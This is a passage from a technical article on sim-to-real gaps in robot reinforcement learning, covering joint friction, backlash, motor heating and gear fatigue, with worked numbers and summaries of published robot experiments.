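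Static friction can stop a joint short of its PD controller's target. With a gain of 50 N·m per radian and static friction of 1 N·m, the joint can stop up to 1/50 = 0.02 radians away, because within that range the controller's torque is too small to move it. At the end of a 0.6 m leg, that is an error of 12 mm.

A deadband in the drive electronics has a similar effect. Motor drivers can lose very small voltages when their transistors switch, and some servos deliberately ignore small position errors. For a command u and a threshold d, a simple model is:

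output = 0 when |u| ≤ d, and u − d·sign(u) otherwise

With the same gain, a threshold of 0.5 N·m leaves position errors of up to 0.01 radians uncorrected. A controller can cancel a known deadband by adding d to each command. Backlash is harder to cancel because the motor has to cross the gap at every reversal, however large the command.

### Friction models for servos

Duclusaud and colleagues tested how much detail a friction model needs. Their baseline was the model common in simulators at the time, which has only K_c and K_v. They then added the extra friction at rest and a term that grows with the load on the gears:

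K_l |τ_m − τ_e|

Here τ_m is the motor torque and τ_e the external torque, with opposite signs when they oppose each other. If a motor holds up a 10 N·m load and K_l is 0.05, the load presses the gears together harder, and this term adds 1 N·m of friction. In more detailed versions, friction depends on whether the motor drives the load or the load drives the motor, or grows with the square of the load.

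The researchers mounted each of four servos on a test bench to swing a weighted pendulum. They recorded about 100 six-second motions per servo, used 75% of them to fit the models and measured the models' position error on the rest. Errors in the table are scaled so that the baseline's is 100 for each servo.

| Servo | Gears | Error with baseline | Error with best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamixel MX-64 | spur gears | 100 | 34 |
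| Dynamixel MX-106 | spur gears | 100 | 50 |
| eRob80:100 | harmonic drive | 100 | 43 |
| eRob80:50 | harmonic drive | 100 | 66 |

On two-joint arms built from these servos, the best models also cut the error by more than half. A detailed model with direction-dependent friction fit the Dynamixel servos best on the bench, but a simpler one did better on the arm, probably because the detailed model had overfitted the bench data. Duclusaud and colleagues tested how well their models predict motion in simulation, but did not train policies with them.

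### How a joint oscillates around its target

A policy can turn the small error left by friction into a permanent oscillation. Suppose it shifts the PD target 50 times a second, each time by a tenth of the joint's remaining error. In a simulator without friction, the joint follows the target and the error soon disappears.

On a real joint with 1 N·m of friction at rest and 0.6 N·m in motion, the same policy can produce this cycle:

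1. The joint rests 0.008 radians short of the goal. The policy keeps shifting the target forward, but friction holds the joint still while the PD torque builds up.
2. After 30 decisions, or 0.6 seconds, the torque rises from −0.2 N·m, left over from the previous cycle, to 1 N·m. The joint breaks free.
3. Friction drops to 0.6 N·m, so the joint accelerates. It jumps 0.016 radians and stops 0.008 radians beyond the goal, with 0.2 N·m of PD torque remaining.
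4. The policy shifts the target back until the joint breaks free in the other direction.

The size of the jump follows from the PD gain. The joint breaks free 0.02 radians from its target, and the PD torque balances moving friction at 0.6/50 = 0.012 radians. Ignoring damping and changes in the target during the jump, the joint swings equally far past that point, to 0.004 radians from the target. The full cycle takes about 1.2 seconds and moves the end of a 0.6 m leg back and forth by about 10 mm. If friction didn't drop once the joint moved, the joint would creep toward the goal instead of jumping past it.

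Backlash causes oscillation by delaying the joint's response. Engineers can estimate the delay with a describing function, which approximates a nonlinear component by its response to a steady back-and-forth motion. The table shows the result when friction holds the joint still while the motor crosses the gap. One full cycle is 360°.

| Motor's swing to each side | Joint's response compared with the motor's | Joint's lag |
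|---|---|---|
| 5 times the free play | 95% | 7° |
| 2 times the free play | 84% | 17° |
| Equal to the free play | 59% | 32° |
| 0.6 times the free play | 21% | 58° |

As a controller damps a large swing, the lag grows, so the controller's corrections arrive later in the cycle. If they arrive late enough, they add energy to the swing instead of removing it, and a small oscillation continues indefinitely. The joint also responds less strongly to small swings, which partly offsets the effect of the lag. Whether a controller oscillates depends on how much delay it tolerates, and high gains often reduce that tolerance.

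### What a policy learns without these effects

In a rigid simulator without friction, a policy can balance a robot with tiny, fast corrections. On hardware, the smallest corrections may not move the joint. If the policy shifts a target angle by 0.01 radians at a gain of 50 N·m per radian, the extra 0.5 N·m doesn't overcome 1 N·m of static friction in a joint at rest. Larger corrections move the joint, but it starts late or jumps too far, and the policy then has to correct that error too.

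It is hard to tell in simulation which gains will cause trouble on hardware. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found that reinforcement learning could succeed in simulation with every kind of PD gains they tried, as long as they adjusted the other training settings. But stiff gains and heavy damping widened the gap between simulated and real motors.

Lowering the gains also has a drawback, because friction can then leave larger position errors. Static friction of 1 N·m can leave an error of 0.1 radians at a gain of 10 N·m per radian, compared with 0.005 radians at 200 N·m per radian. Duclusaud and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often uses low gains, which make an accurate friction model more important.

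Vibration can also appear in simulation. The MuJoCo guide attributes it mostly to very high gains and sometimes to joints that repeatedly stick and slip, and suggests a smaller time step or more armature. If engineers set the armature above the real reflected inertia, the simulation becomes steady but the real robot can still vibrate.

### The Saturn Lite experiments

In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how static friction affects Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot from Lenovo. Its joints have waterproof seals that rub as the joints turn. Removing the seals reduced static friction by 70%, but the researchers kept them because the robot needed waterproofing.

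They compared its lower-leg motors with those of the Unitree Go1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, with no load attached.

| Lower-leg motor | Unitree Go1 | Saturn Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 0.0481 N·m | 0.442 N·m |
| Share of maximum torque | 0.13% | 0.98% |

Saturn Lite had about nine times as much friction, though it was still less than 1% of the motor's maximum torque. Friction may have been higher under the robot's weight, because servo experiments by Duclusaud and colleagues showed that load can increase it.

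Hu and colleagues trained policies in three ways and tested each in a second simulator, Webots, and on the robot. The first used domain randomization, which varied properties such as joint inertia, damping and motor strength but left out static friction. The second replaced the simulated PD controller with an actuator network, a neural network that predicts torque from recent joint angles and speeds. The third added static friction to the domain randomization.

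| Training method | Webots | Real robot, flat ground | Real robot, stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | best performance | walked backward, but fell when walking forward | no result given |
| Actuator network | behaved abnormally, then failed | walked forward unsteadily | failed |
| Randomization with static friction | jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | walked steadily | climbed |

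The policy that did best in Webots couldn't walk forward on the real robot. Testing in a second simulator therefore favored the wrong policy, presumably because Webots didn't reproduce the real joints' friction either.

The actuator network had learned only from recordings of the robot walking backward on flat ground, because the first policy could do nothing else safely. Hu and colleagues suspect these limited data are why it failed on stairs, so the result is weak evidence about actuator networks trained on broader data.

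The comparison between the two versions of domain randomization is more informative, and it supports the idea that static friction was the main cause of the failure. But the researchers describe the results only in words and don't report how many attempts each policy made. Their friction model also used the same friction at rest and in motion, so it couldn't reproduce the drop in friction that makes a joint jump when it starts to move.

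Adding friction made training harder. When Hu and colleagues put the measured value into the simulator from the start, the robot learned to stand still. They think friction blocked the random movements a policy needs early in training to discover how to walk. Adding the full amount to the simulator after they had already trained a policy also failed. Adding it gradually produced a policy that made the real robot jitter so badly it could hardly stand.

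They solved this by varying static friction between zero and 1.2 times the measured value. Some simulated robots then had almost no friction, so the policy could learn to walk, while others had as much as the real robot. The policy also learned to infer properties such as friction from recent sensor readings, so it could adapt to the joints it was controlling.

### Backlash in OpenAI's robot hand

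OpenAI had included backlash in training several years earlier. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the fingers of a Shadow Dexterous Hand. Tendons move the real hand's joints and cause substantial backlash, but the MuJoCo model applied torque directly to the joints.

The researchers gave each simulated joint a slack variable s between −1 and 1, which recorded where the joint was within its free play. For a command a and a time step Δt, the program updated it like this:

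s′ = clip(s + a δ Δt, −1, 1)

The parameter δ, which has a separate value for each direction, sets how quickly the joint takes up slack. After a reversal, the program blocked the command until s reached the opposite end of its range, then let the command through in full. Larger commands took up the slack faster. The researchers fitted δ to recordings of the real hand and varied it between training episodes.

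The policy achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row over ten trials on the robot. Another policy, trained without a group of added effects that included backlash, achieved a median of 2. The group also included delayed and noisy commands, lost position readings and random forces on the block, so the experiment doesn't show how much backlash contributed. A later version of the task in *Isaac Gym* (2021) left out both backlash and command delays.

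More recent work also exposes policies to transmission faults during training. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) describes a method that randomly makes some of a robot hand's joints repeat their previous command for a few steps. The policy then can't depend on all the joints responding at the same moment, because they don't in real hands with backlash and motor lag.

In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) used a conventional controller to suppress most of the vibration in a car powertrain, and a learned policy to add a limited correction for backlash and other differences from the model. They trained the policy in simulation with randomly varied dynamics, and it worked without further tuning on a real test bench that had backlash.

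### When friction helps

Friction can support some or all of the load on a stationary joint without using energy. Suppose gravity pulls on a joint with 5 N·m and static friction is 1 N·m. The motor needs only 4 N·m to stop the joint from falling, and because heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, it produces 36% less heat than it would without friction. Raising the load takes more than 6 N·m, so friction reduces the torque the motor needs only while the joint holds still or moves down.

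Some gearboxes can hold a load with the motor off. Duclusaud and colleagues give the example of a self-locking screw, in which the load creates so much friction that it can't turn the motor. A simulator without friction would penalize the policy for motor torque that the real joint doesn't need to hold the load.

Friction can also absorb jitter too weak to move a joint, and it damps larger vibrations. Compliance can soften impacts.

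A policy can also exploit too much simulated friction. If the joint in the example has 2 N·m of static friction in the simulator, the policy can hold the 5 N·m load with 3 N·m of motor torque. The real joint has only 1 N·m of friction, so the same motor torque can hold at most 4 N·m and the limb sinks.

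## Motor heating

If a motor generates heat faster than it loses it, the robot eventually has to reduce the motor's torque or shut down. Ségas and colleagues report that a standard Unitree Go2 walking without a payload overheated after about two hours, while its battery still had charge. In a simulator that doesn't model temperature, the same robot could keep walking indefinitely without overheating.

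### How torque becomes heat

A current i through a resistance R produces i²R watts of heat. Since torque is roughly proportional to current, the heat P grows with the square of the torque:

P = k τ²

Twice the torque produces four times the heat. The constant k depends on the motor and its gearing. The motor's temperature T then changes at a rate given by:

C dT/dt = P − g(T − T_a)

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. T_a is the temperature of the surroundings, and g is the thermal conductance, the watts of heat that escape for each degree the motor is hotter than its surroundings. Engineers often quote the inverse of g, the thermal resistance. At constant torque, the motor's temperature rises quickly at first, then levels off at T_a + P/g.

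The windings' resistance also rises with temperature, by about 0.39% per degree for copper. At the same torque, a motor at 86 °C therefore produces 24% more heat than one at 25 °C.

### Ten newton-metres at a hip

Ségas and colleagues measured these constants for the Go2. Its hip motors have a k of 0.494 watts per (N·m)² and a heat capacity of 421 joules per degree, and the robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C.

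A hip that holds 10 N·m produces 49 watts of heat. Ignoring cooling and other heat sources, it warms by 0.12 °C per second, or 2.3 °C in 20 seconds. Starting at 25 °C, it reaches the shutdown temperature in just under nine minutes.

The last column of the table also accounts for the rising resistance, the heat from idle electronics, and the cooling of a front hip on a standing robot. It assumes the air and the neighboring parts stay at 25 °C.

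| Torque | Heat at 25 °C | Rise in 20 s, no cooling | Time to 86 °C, no cooling | Time to 86 °C, fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 N·m | 8 W | 0.4 °C | 54 min | never (settles at 74 °C) |
| 5 N·m | 12 W | 0.6 °C | 35 min | 59 min |
| 10 N·m | 49 W | 2.3 °C | 8.7 min | 8.5 min |
| 20 N·m | 198 W | 9.4 °C | 2.2 min | 2.0 min |

At 10 N·m, cooling makes little difference because heat escapes slowly and the motor's rising resistance generates extra heat that offsets most of what escapes. At 4 N·m, cooling keeps the motor from ever overheating.

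### Peak and continuous torque

Continuous torque is the most a motor can deliver indefinitely without exceeding its temperature limit. The front hip motor in the table has a continuous torque of about 4.5 N·m, and less once the neighboring parts warm up. Peak torque is the most a motor can deliver briefly.

The torque an actuator can deliver briefly can be much higher than the torque it can sustain. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm whose upper-arm actuators can deliver 180 N·m for 26 seconds or 56 N·m for 30 minutes. The higher torque is 3.2 times the lower one and produces about ten times the heat. An actuator alternating between 180 N·m and rest could therefore work only about 10% of the time without exceeding the average heat output of a steady 56 N·m.

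A task can require both sustained and burst torque. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) gives the example of repeated lifting from the floor, where a knee or hip sustains 150 N·m for minutes and reaches 300 N·m in bursts. A simulator with a single torque limit of 300 N·m would allow the burst torque for the whole task.

Better cooling raises a motor's continuous torque, but only in proportion to the square root of the improvement in cooling. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) found that fans cut an actuator's thermal resistance by a factor of 3.5, which nearly doubled the current it could safely carry continuously. The fans barely changed its heat capacity, so they would help much less during bursts of a few seconds.

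Some humanoids now use liquid cooling. On April 19, 2026, Lightning, a robot made by the phone company Honor, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), roboticist Yanran Ding says motors could already handle short runs, but over long distances "the cooling is the bottleneck".

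The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* reports that Lightning's cooling system circulates more than four litres per minute. If the liquid were water, that flow would carry away about 280 watts for each degree it warmed. People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026) reports that teams combined liquid and air cooling to lower joint temperatures from 70–80 °C to around 60 °C. But the race doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cooling, since teams also improved their robots' batteries, materials and control. Liquid cooling adds weight, cost and power consumption.

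### Why training misses the heat

Temperature, like battery charge and wear, is part of a robot's cumulative hardware state, the conditions that carry over from one task to the next. Training in short episodes hides this state.

The first is the reset, which starts every episode with a cool robot. A hip that works at 10 N·m throughout a 20-second episode warms by about 2 °C, and it would take 26 such episodes in a row, without a reset, to reach the shutdown temperature. A policy can therefore train for thousands of simulated hours without any motor running for more than 20 seconds at a time. Adding temperature to the simulator doesn't solve this if every episode starts cool. Even a perfect simulation of Kim and colleagues' actuator could hold 180 N·m for a whole episode, because the real one can do that for 26 seconds.

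The second is credit assignment, or working out which earlier commands caused a later reward or penalty. Learning algorithms usually give less weight to later rewards. Suppose a policy makes 50 decisions per second and the algorithm discounts future reward by 1% per decision, a common choice. A penalty two seconds away then counts for 37% of its value, and one 20 seconds away for 0.004%. A shutdown nine minutes away has practically no influence, so longer episodes alone wouldn't teach the policy to avoid it.

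Penalizing a motor's current temperature gives only a weak signal. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 extra watts of heat raise the temperature by about 0.5 °C in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 °C.

Heat still affects what the policy can do on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that temperature-dependent limits can make the same command produce a different result later in a task. The test actuator in *Accessible Torque Bandwidth of a Series Elastic Actuator Considering the Thermodynamic Limitations* (2020) has a processor that reduces the motor's drive signal when the windings exceed 130 °C, which can make the actuator's behavior unpredictable. A policy trained only with cool motors has not been trained to balance when heat weakens a knee.

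### Putting temperature into the simulation and reward

*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a thermal model of the four-legged Unitree A1 to the simulator. The model calculates the temperature of each of the 12 motors, accounting for heat flow between them. The policy receives these temperatures as inputs.

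To get a useful signal from short episodes, the researchers started many of them with motors close to the 60 °C limit or up to 10 °C above it. They also rewarded the rate of heating instead of the temperature alone, using a condition that each motor should satisfy:

−dT/dt + γ(T_max − T) ≥ 0

T_max is the temperature limit, and γ is a positive constant. The allowed heating rate falls as the motor gets hotter and reaches zero at T_max. Above T_max, the motor has to cool. The reward subtracts the amount by which each motor violates the condition. Because the heating rate responds to torque immediately, the penalty arrives soon after the commands that caused it.

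In a test with a 3 kg payload at 1 m/s on flat ground, a policy without this penalty overheated the front-left knee motor in about seven minutes. The thermal policy walked for at least 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. But the runs took place outdoors and didn't start at the same motor temperatures, so the exact ratio between the two times is uncertain.

In simulation, the thermal policy held the body higher and used less joint torque for about the same vertical force on the ground. A straighter leg needs less torque because the knee is closer to the line of the force. For example, a 50 N force acting 0.1 m from the knee requires 5 N·m of torque. At 0.05 m, it requires 2.5 N·m, and the motor produces a quarter of the heat.

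The policy also kept to cautious postures when the motors were cool. Qian and colleagues say this limits its mobility and makes it worse on steep slopes and stairs.

### A second policy for hot motors

Members of the same group tried to fix this in Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. They first trained a policy to cross rough terrain with no regard for temperature, then froze it and trained a second policy to correct its commands:

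target angles = standing angles + first policy's command + correction

Only the second policy receives the motor temperatures. Its reward penalizes heating, with a weight that grows exponentially when a motor is hot, and also penalizes large corrections. When the motors are cool, the correction with the lowest penalty is close to zero, so the robot moves almost as the first policy would.

In simulation, the researchers had the robot carry 3 kg over stairs and 20° slopes, with 300 trials for each condition. The combined policies performed about as well as the first policy alone when the motors started at 30 °C. When the motors started at 58 °C, the first policy alone overheated a motor in about 70% of trials, compared with under 10% for the combination.

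That protection kept the motors cooler, but the robot often didn't complete the task. When its motors were hot, it drifted off its planned path in about 70% of the trials on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. Wan and colleagues explain that it changed heading to limit the temperature rise.

They also took the A1 on a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The first policy alone overheated a knee motor in about five minutes, before the halfway point. With the second policy added, the robot finished in about 13 minutes and its hottest motor stayed below 50 °C. That run therefore didn't test how the real robot behaves near the 60 °C limit, where the simulated robot drifted.

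A single policy with temperature inputs, similar to the one Qian and colleagues trained, fell on the stairs. But Wan and colleagues had trained its thermal behavior on nearly flat ground, because the policy had learned to stand still when trained on rough terrain. The comparison shows how hard it was to train one policy to manage motor heat and walk on rough terrain with their method, though other training methods might work better.

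### Penalizing where the temperature is heading

Ségas and colleagues left temperature out of the policy's inputs and penalized the temperatures the motors would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. A change in gait alters these predicted temperatures within about a second, even though the motors take tens of minutes to reach them.

The prediction comes from a thermal network with 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor j follows:

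C dT_j/dt = Q_j − g_j(T_j − T_a) − Σ g_jk(T_j − T_k)

Q_j is the heat from torque, friction and idle electronics. The second term is heat lost to the air, which increases with walking speed. The sum covers heat that flows to neighboring motors and the body. Between motors, heat flows most easily between the thigh and calf motors of the same leg, which sit side by side, so a calf motor that works hard also warms the thigh motor.

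The researchers fitted the network to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. Temperatures alone can't determine all of its constants, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and conductance would produce the same temperatures. They therefore set the scale with measurements of electrical power. Without those measurements, the fitted model's idle power for the robot was 18 watts instead of the measured 44.

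On 12 test runs not used for fitting, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.97 °C across all motors and 0.85 °C for the hottest one. The tests included a second Go2, several controllers, payloads of up to 10 kg and speeds of up to 1.4 m/s. The root-mean-square error across all motors did not exceed 1.25 °C in any run.

The final temperatures are those at which dT/dt is zero for every node. This turns the network into 13 linear equations:

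A T_ss = b

T_ss is the list of final temperatures. A and b depend on the air temperature, the walking speed, and the recent averages of each joint's squared torque and absolute speed. A computer can solve the equations in microseconds, so the training program does this at every step for every simulated robot. It converts each motor's final temperature to a score and combines the 12 scores:

s_j = max(0, (T_ss,j − 40)/40)

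r = ((1/12) Σ s_j²⁰)^(1/20)

The reward subtracts 0.2r. Raising each score to the 20th power makes r depend mostly on the hottest motor. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the others for 40 °C or less, r is 0.88. If all 12 are heading for 60 °C, r is 0.5. An ordinary average would give 0.08 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the reward would favor the gait with the overheated motor.

The simulated motors cool better when the robot moves faster, so a policy could have gained reward by exceeding the commanded speed. To prevent this, the researchers calculated cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

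### Total energy and the hottest joint

A penalty on total energy adds up the effort of all the joints, but one hot motor is enough to shut the robot down. Suppose a robot has 12 motors with the Go2 hip's heating constant, and two gaits are available:

| Gait | Torque | Total winding heat | Heat in hottest motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 N·m at all 12 joints | 53 W | 4 W |
| Uneven | 8 N·m at one joint, 1 N·m at the other 11 | 37 W | 32 W |

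The uneven gait produces 30% less heat in total, so an energy penalty favors it if both gaits do the same mechanical work. But its busiest motor overheats in about 14 minutes, while the even gait keeps every motor within its continuous torque rating.

For comparison, Ségas and colleagues used an unmodified policy whose reward already penalized joint power and its uneven distribution across joints. In simulation with a 5 kg payload, the policy's hottest motor was still heading for an average of 131 °C. If a reward penalizes only the unevenness, a policy can also reduce the penalty by heating the cool joints.

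A policy can still save energy while protecting the hottest motor. On the real Go2, the thermal policy drew 142 watts at 1 m/s with the payload, compared with 244 watts for the unmodified policy. The thermal policy walked upright on straighter legs, while the unmodified policy crouched.

### Nineteen minutes against 174

Ségas and colleagues ran both policies until the robot overheated or the battery ran out. They did this once on flat ground at 1 m/s with a 5 kg payload, and once without a payload on a factory circuit with stairs and ramps.

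| Test | Policy | Room temperature | Time | Distance | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, 5 kg | Unmodified | 22 °C | 19 min | 1.1 km | Overheated |
| Flat ground, 5 kg | Thermal | 26 °C | 174 min | 10.0 km | Empty battery |
| Factory circuit | Unmodified | 23 °C | 111 min | 6.2 km | Overheated |
| Factory circuit | Thermal | 25 °C | 193 min | 11.2 km | Empty battery |

The unmodified policy ran in cooler rooms, so room temperature can't explain why it overheated first. Each row is a single run, so the results don't show how much the times vary between runs. Still, ordinary variation couldn't plausibly explain a ninefold difference on flat ground.

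The final temperature also agrees with the model. From the torques and speeds measured in the payload run, the model predicts that the hottest motor would settle at about 77 °C in a 30 °C room, or about 73 °C in the actual 26 °C room. The motor finished at about 72 °C, 14 °C below the shutdown temperature.

The robot may not have needed such an elaborate reward. The researchers also trained a stronger comparison policy by adding a plain penalty on squared torque, with the largest weight that still let policies learn to walk on every terrain. They compared it with the thermal policy only in simulation. When the robot was carrying 5 kg in a 30 °C room, its hottest motor was heading for an average of 80 °C with the squared-torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal reward.

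Most of the drop from 131 °C therefore came from a penalty that doesn't require a thermal model. Under the thermal policy, the real robot ran about 5 °C hotter than the simulation predicted. If the same were true of the squared-torque policy, its hottest motor would settle at about 85 °C in a 30 °C room, just below the shutdown temperature, and at about 81 °C in the 26 °C room used for the real test. The robot might also have emptied its battery before overheating. The thermal reward's clearest advantage is the extra 8 °C of margin, which would matter with a heavier load or in a hotter room.

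That margin came with a modest loss of accuracy in simulation. On the hardest stairs, the thermal policy's speed errors were 18–19% larger than the unmodified policy's, or about 0.02–0.03 m/s, though its speed was more accurate going up slopes. The squared-torque policy had similar speed errors on stairs, so the larger errors may come from using less torque in general.

Because the thermal policy has no temperature input, it can't use more torque when the motors are cool or protect them when they are hot. The reward also treats about a second of effort as if it would continue forever, which could discourage short bursts that a cool motor could handle. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate governor that uses the model's live predictions to adjust the robot's commanded speed.

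## Fatigue and wear

Gear damage lasts until someone replaces the gear, unlike overheating, which ends when the motor cools. Common simulators don't model this damage, so their gears don't wear out however long a policy trains.

Moving parts fail in three main ways:

- Overload: a single load exceeds the part's strength, and the part bends or breaks at once.
- Fatigue: repeated loads, each too small to break the part, slowly grow a crack until it does break.
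- Wear: surfaces that rub together lose material, so the gaps between them widen.

### The broken throwing arm

In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025), Fey, Margolis and colleagues at MIT trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw balls, lift dumbbells and pull a sled. During development, two of the arm's links failed and a third bent slightly. The researchers attribute the damage to overload from fast motions, which they say stressed the links beyond their yield strength, the stress at which a material deforms permanently.

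The researchers reinforced four links and added bearings so that the motors no longer carried the load alone. The robot then threw a 100-gram ball about 20 m.

Their simulator reduced the available torque at high speed and capped the arm's total power, but neither limit accounts for the strength of a link, so even a perfect motor model would not have predicted the break. After the repair, the team updated the links' masses and inertias in the simulator, and they suggest adding structural limits to training in future work.

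### Adding up fatigue damage

Engineers measure fatigue by loading samples of a material repeatedly until they break. The results form a stress-life curve, which often follows Basquin's law:

N = a S^(−b)

N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the size of the stress swing in each cycle, and a and b are material constants. If b is 9, a plausible value for steel gear teeth, doubling the stress divides the life by 2⁹, or 512.

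*MOBIUS* (Schperberg, Tanaka et al., 2025) uses stress-life curves to estimate the life of a gear in a 10.3 kg two-legged robot. At a torque of 2.5 N·m, the calculated stress is 496 MPa, which gives a life of about 280,000 cycles. The paper identifies repeated walking impacts as the risk. If each step loaded a tooth once and the leg took one step per second, the gear would last about 78 hours.

Real loads vary, so engineers add up the damage with Miner's rule:

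D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles at the first stress level, and N₁ is the number that would cause failure at that level alone. The part should fail when D reaches 1. The rule is approximate, partly because it ignores the order in which the loads occur.

To use it, an engineer must first divide an irregular stress history into cycles. Rainflow counting does this by finding a swing no larger than the swings just before and after it, counting it as a cycle, and removing it. Suppose the stress goes from 0 to 100, then to 60, 90 and back to 0 MPa. The swing from 60 to 90 is smaller than the swings on either side, so it counts as a cycle of 30 MPa. Removing it leaves one cycle of 100 MPa. With b equal to 9, the small cycle does 0.002% as much damage as the large one.

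### Ball bearings and the average load

Ball bearings also fail by fatigue, as the balls repeatedly press on the same metal tracks. The standard formula for their life is:

L₁₀ = (C/P)³

L₁₀ is the life, in millions of revolutions, that 90% of a group of identical bearings should reach. P is the load, and C is the bearing's catalog load rating. Doubling the load divides the life by eight.

Suppose a bearing normally carries a steady load, but a new policy doubles it in one revolution out of ten. Each of the heavy revolutions does eight times the usual damage, so the average damage per revolution is:

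0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7

Damage accumulates 70% faster, so the expected life falls to about 59% of its previous value, even though the average load rises by only 10%. A steady 10% rise in load would increase damage by 33%.

The table shows how the same pattern, with double the load in one cycle out of ten, affects quantities that depend on load in different ways.

| Quantity | Grows with | Compared with steady load |
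|---|---|---|
| Average torque | load | 1.1 times |
| Heat in the motor windings | load squared | 1.3 times |
| Ball-bearing damage | load cubed | 1.7 times |
| Gear-tooth fatigue, if b = 9 | load to the ninth power | 52 times |

Rare peaks can therefore dominate fatigue. If one gear-tooth cycle in a thousand carries double the load, the average load rises by 0.1%, but the expected life falls by about a third. Such peaks barely change penalties on average torque or winding heat.

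### Wear depends on distance

A common model of wear is Archard's law:

V = k F s / H

V is the volume of material lost, F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s is the distance they slide, H is the hardness of the softer surface, and k is a measured constant. Doubling the force only doubles the wear, so rare peaks matter much less than they do for fatigue. Small motions matter more, because all sliding adds to the wear.

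*Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (2026) applied the law to a walking mechanism with ten pin joints and one rotating crank. Changing the mechanism's geometry cut the calculated wear per cycle by 56% in total and by 82% at the pin that originally wore fastest. The crank's bearing then wore fastest. Its wear fell by only 20%, because the crank must make a full turn every cycle whatever the geometry. The study optimized a machine's design, whereas a policy for an existing robot can change only the forces and the sliding distance.

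### What a policy learns when nothing breaks

In a simulator that doesn't model damage, a hard landing lowers the reward only if it makes the robot fall, slow down or incur some other penalty. Suppose a 12 kg robot lands at 2 m/s. Bending its legs to stop over 10 cm takes an average force of 240 N in addition to its weight, while stopping over 1 cm takes 2,400 N. The stiff landing is quicker, so a reward for speed can favor it.

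Averaging the force also removes the difference between the two landings. Over a complete, repeating stride on level ground, the average vertical force on the feet equals the robot's weight, however hard the robot lands.

Torque reversals are another way to gain speed in simulation with little penalty. Holding a joint still with 10 N·m produces the same winding heat and has the same average torque magnitude as alternating between 10 and −10 N·m. But the steady torque stresses the gears once, while a torque that alternates five times a second stresses them 18,000 times an hour. Each reversal also makes the motor cross the backlash, so the gear teeth collide on the other side.

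Jitter, which often comes from free effort or a policy's overreaction to noise, can multiply the number of stress cycles. At 25 Hz it adds 90,000 cycles an hour, compared with 5,400 for a leg that takes 1.5 strides a second. Whether this matters depends on the size of the jitter:

- If jitter loads the gears as heavily as a stride does, it adds almost 17 times the strides' fatigue damage.
- If its load swings are half as large and b is 9, it adds only about 3%.

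But even small jitter causes wear. If each stride swings a joint forward by one radian and back, jitter of 0.005 radians to each side increases the sliding distance by about 17%.

### The soccer robots' knees

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained 51 cm humanoid robots to play one-on-one soccer. Fast gaits and kicks stressed the knees when a foot hit the ground or the ball, and the knee gears broke.

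The researchers penalized torque peaks above 5 N·m at the knee joints, calculating the torque from the simulator's constraint forces. Capping motor torque at 5 N·m would have had no effect, because the simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 N·m and the dangerous loads came from impacts.

With this penalty and another that kept the robot upright, the policies rarely broke knee gears. Haarnoja and colleagues don't report how many broke before and after, or whether each gear failed from a single overload or from fatigue. The robot still needed maintenance because the hip joints worked loose and the position sensors lost calibration, which quickly degraded performance.

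### A hopper's front flip

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a more recent version of this approach in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* to train a 12.45 kg one-legged robot to do a front flip. When they trained it without a penalty on transmission load, the sun gear (the central gear of a planetary gearbox) fractured on the second trial. With the penalty, the robot completed eight trials without a failure.

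The program converts the force of each contact into a torque at every joint and averages the torque's magnitude over the time between two policy decisions. The penalty rises steeply as this average approaches a limit. The ankle's linked mechanism can redistribute an impact and put a high load on one actuator, so penalizing the contact force alone would not have been enough.

Kang and colleagues found that policies could still overload the gears occasionally, because an impact is brief and the reward for the rest of the flip is large. They therefore ended the training episode with 50% probability whenever the load exceeded a critical value. This penalizes loads that could break a gear without ending so many early attempts that the policy can't learn.

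Eight trials show that the gear can survive several flips, but not how many it would survive before failing. The penalty also depends on an average over a short interval, which can understate a very brief peak, and the peak matters most for fatigue.

A similar reward can protect a robot that is already falling. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that takes over when a fall becomes unavoidable and reduces damage to vulnerable parts. The reward compares the load on each joint with a threshold from the hardware specifications. The researchers also had to deal with overlaps in the simulation, which sometimes produced enormous contact forces that no real robot would experience. Fatigue calculations magnify such errors. If damage grows with the ninth power of load (b = 9), overestimating a load by 10% more than doubles the calculated damage.

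### Training for a longer life

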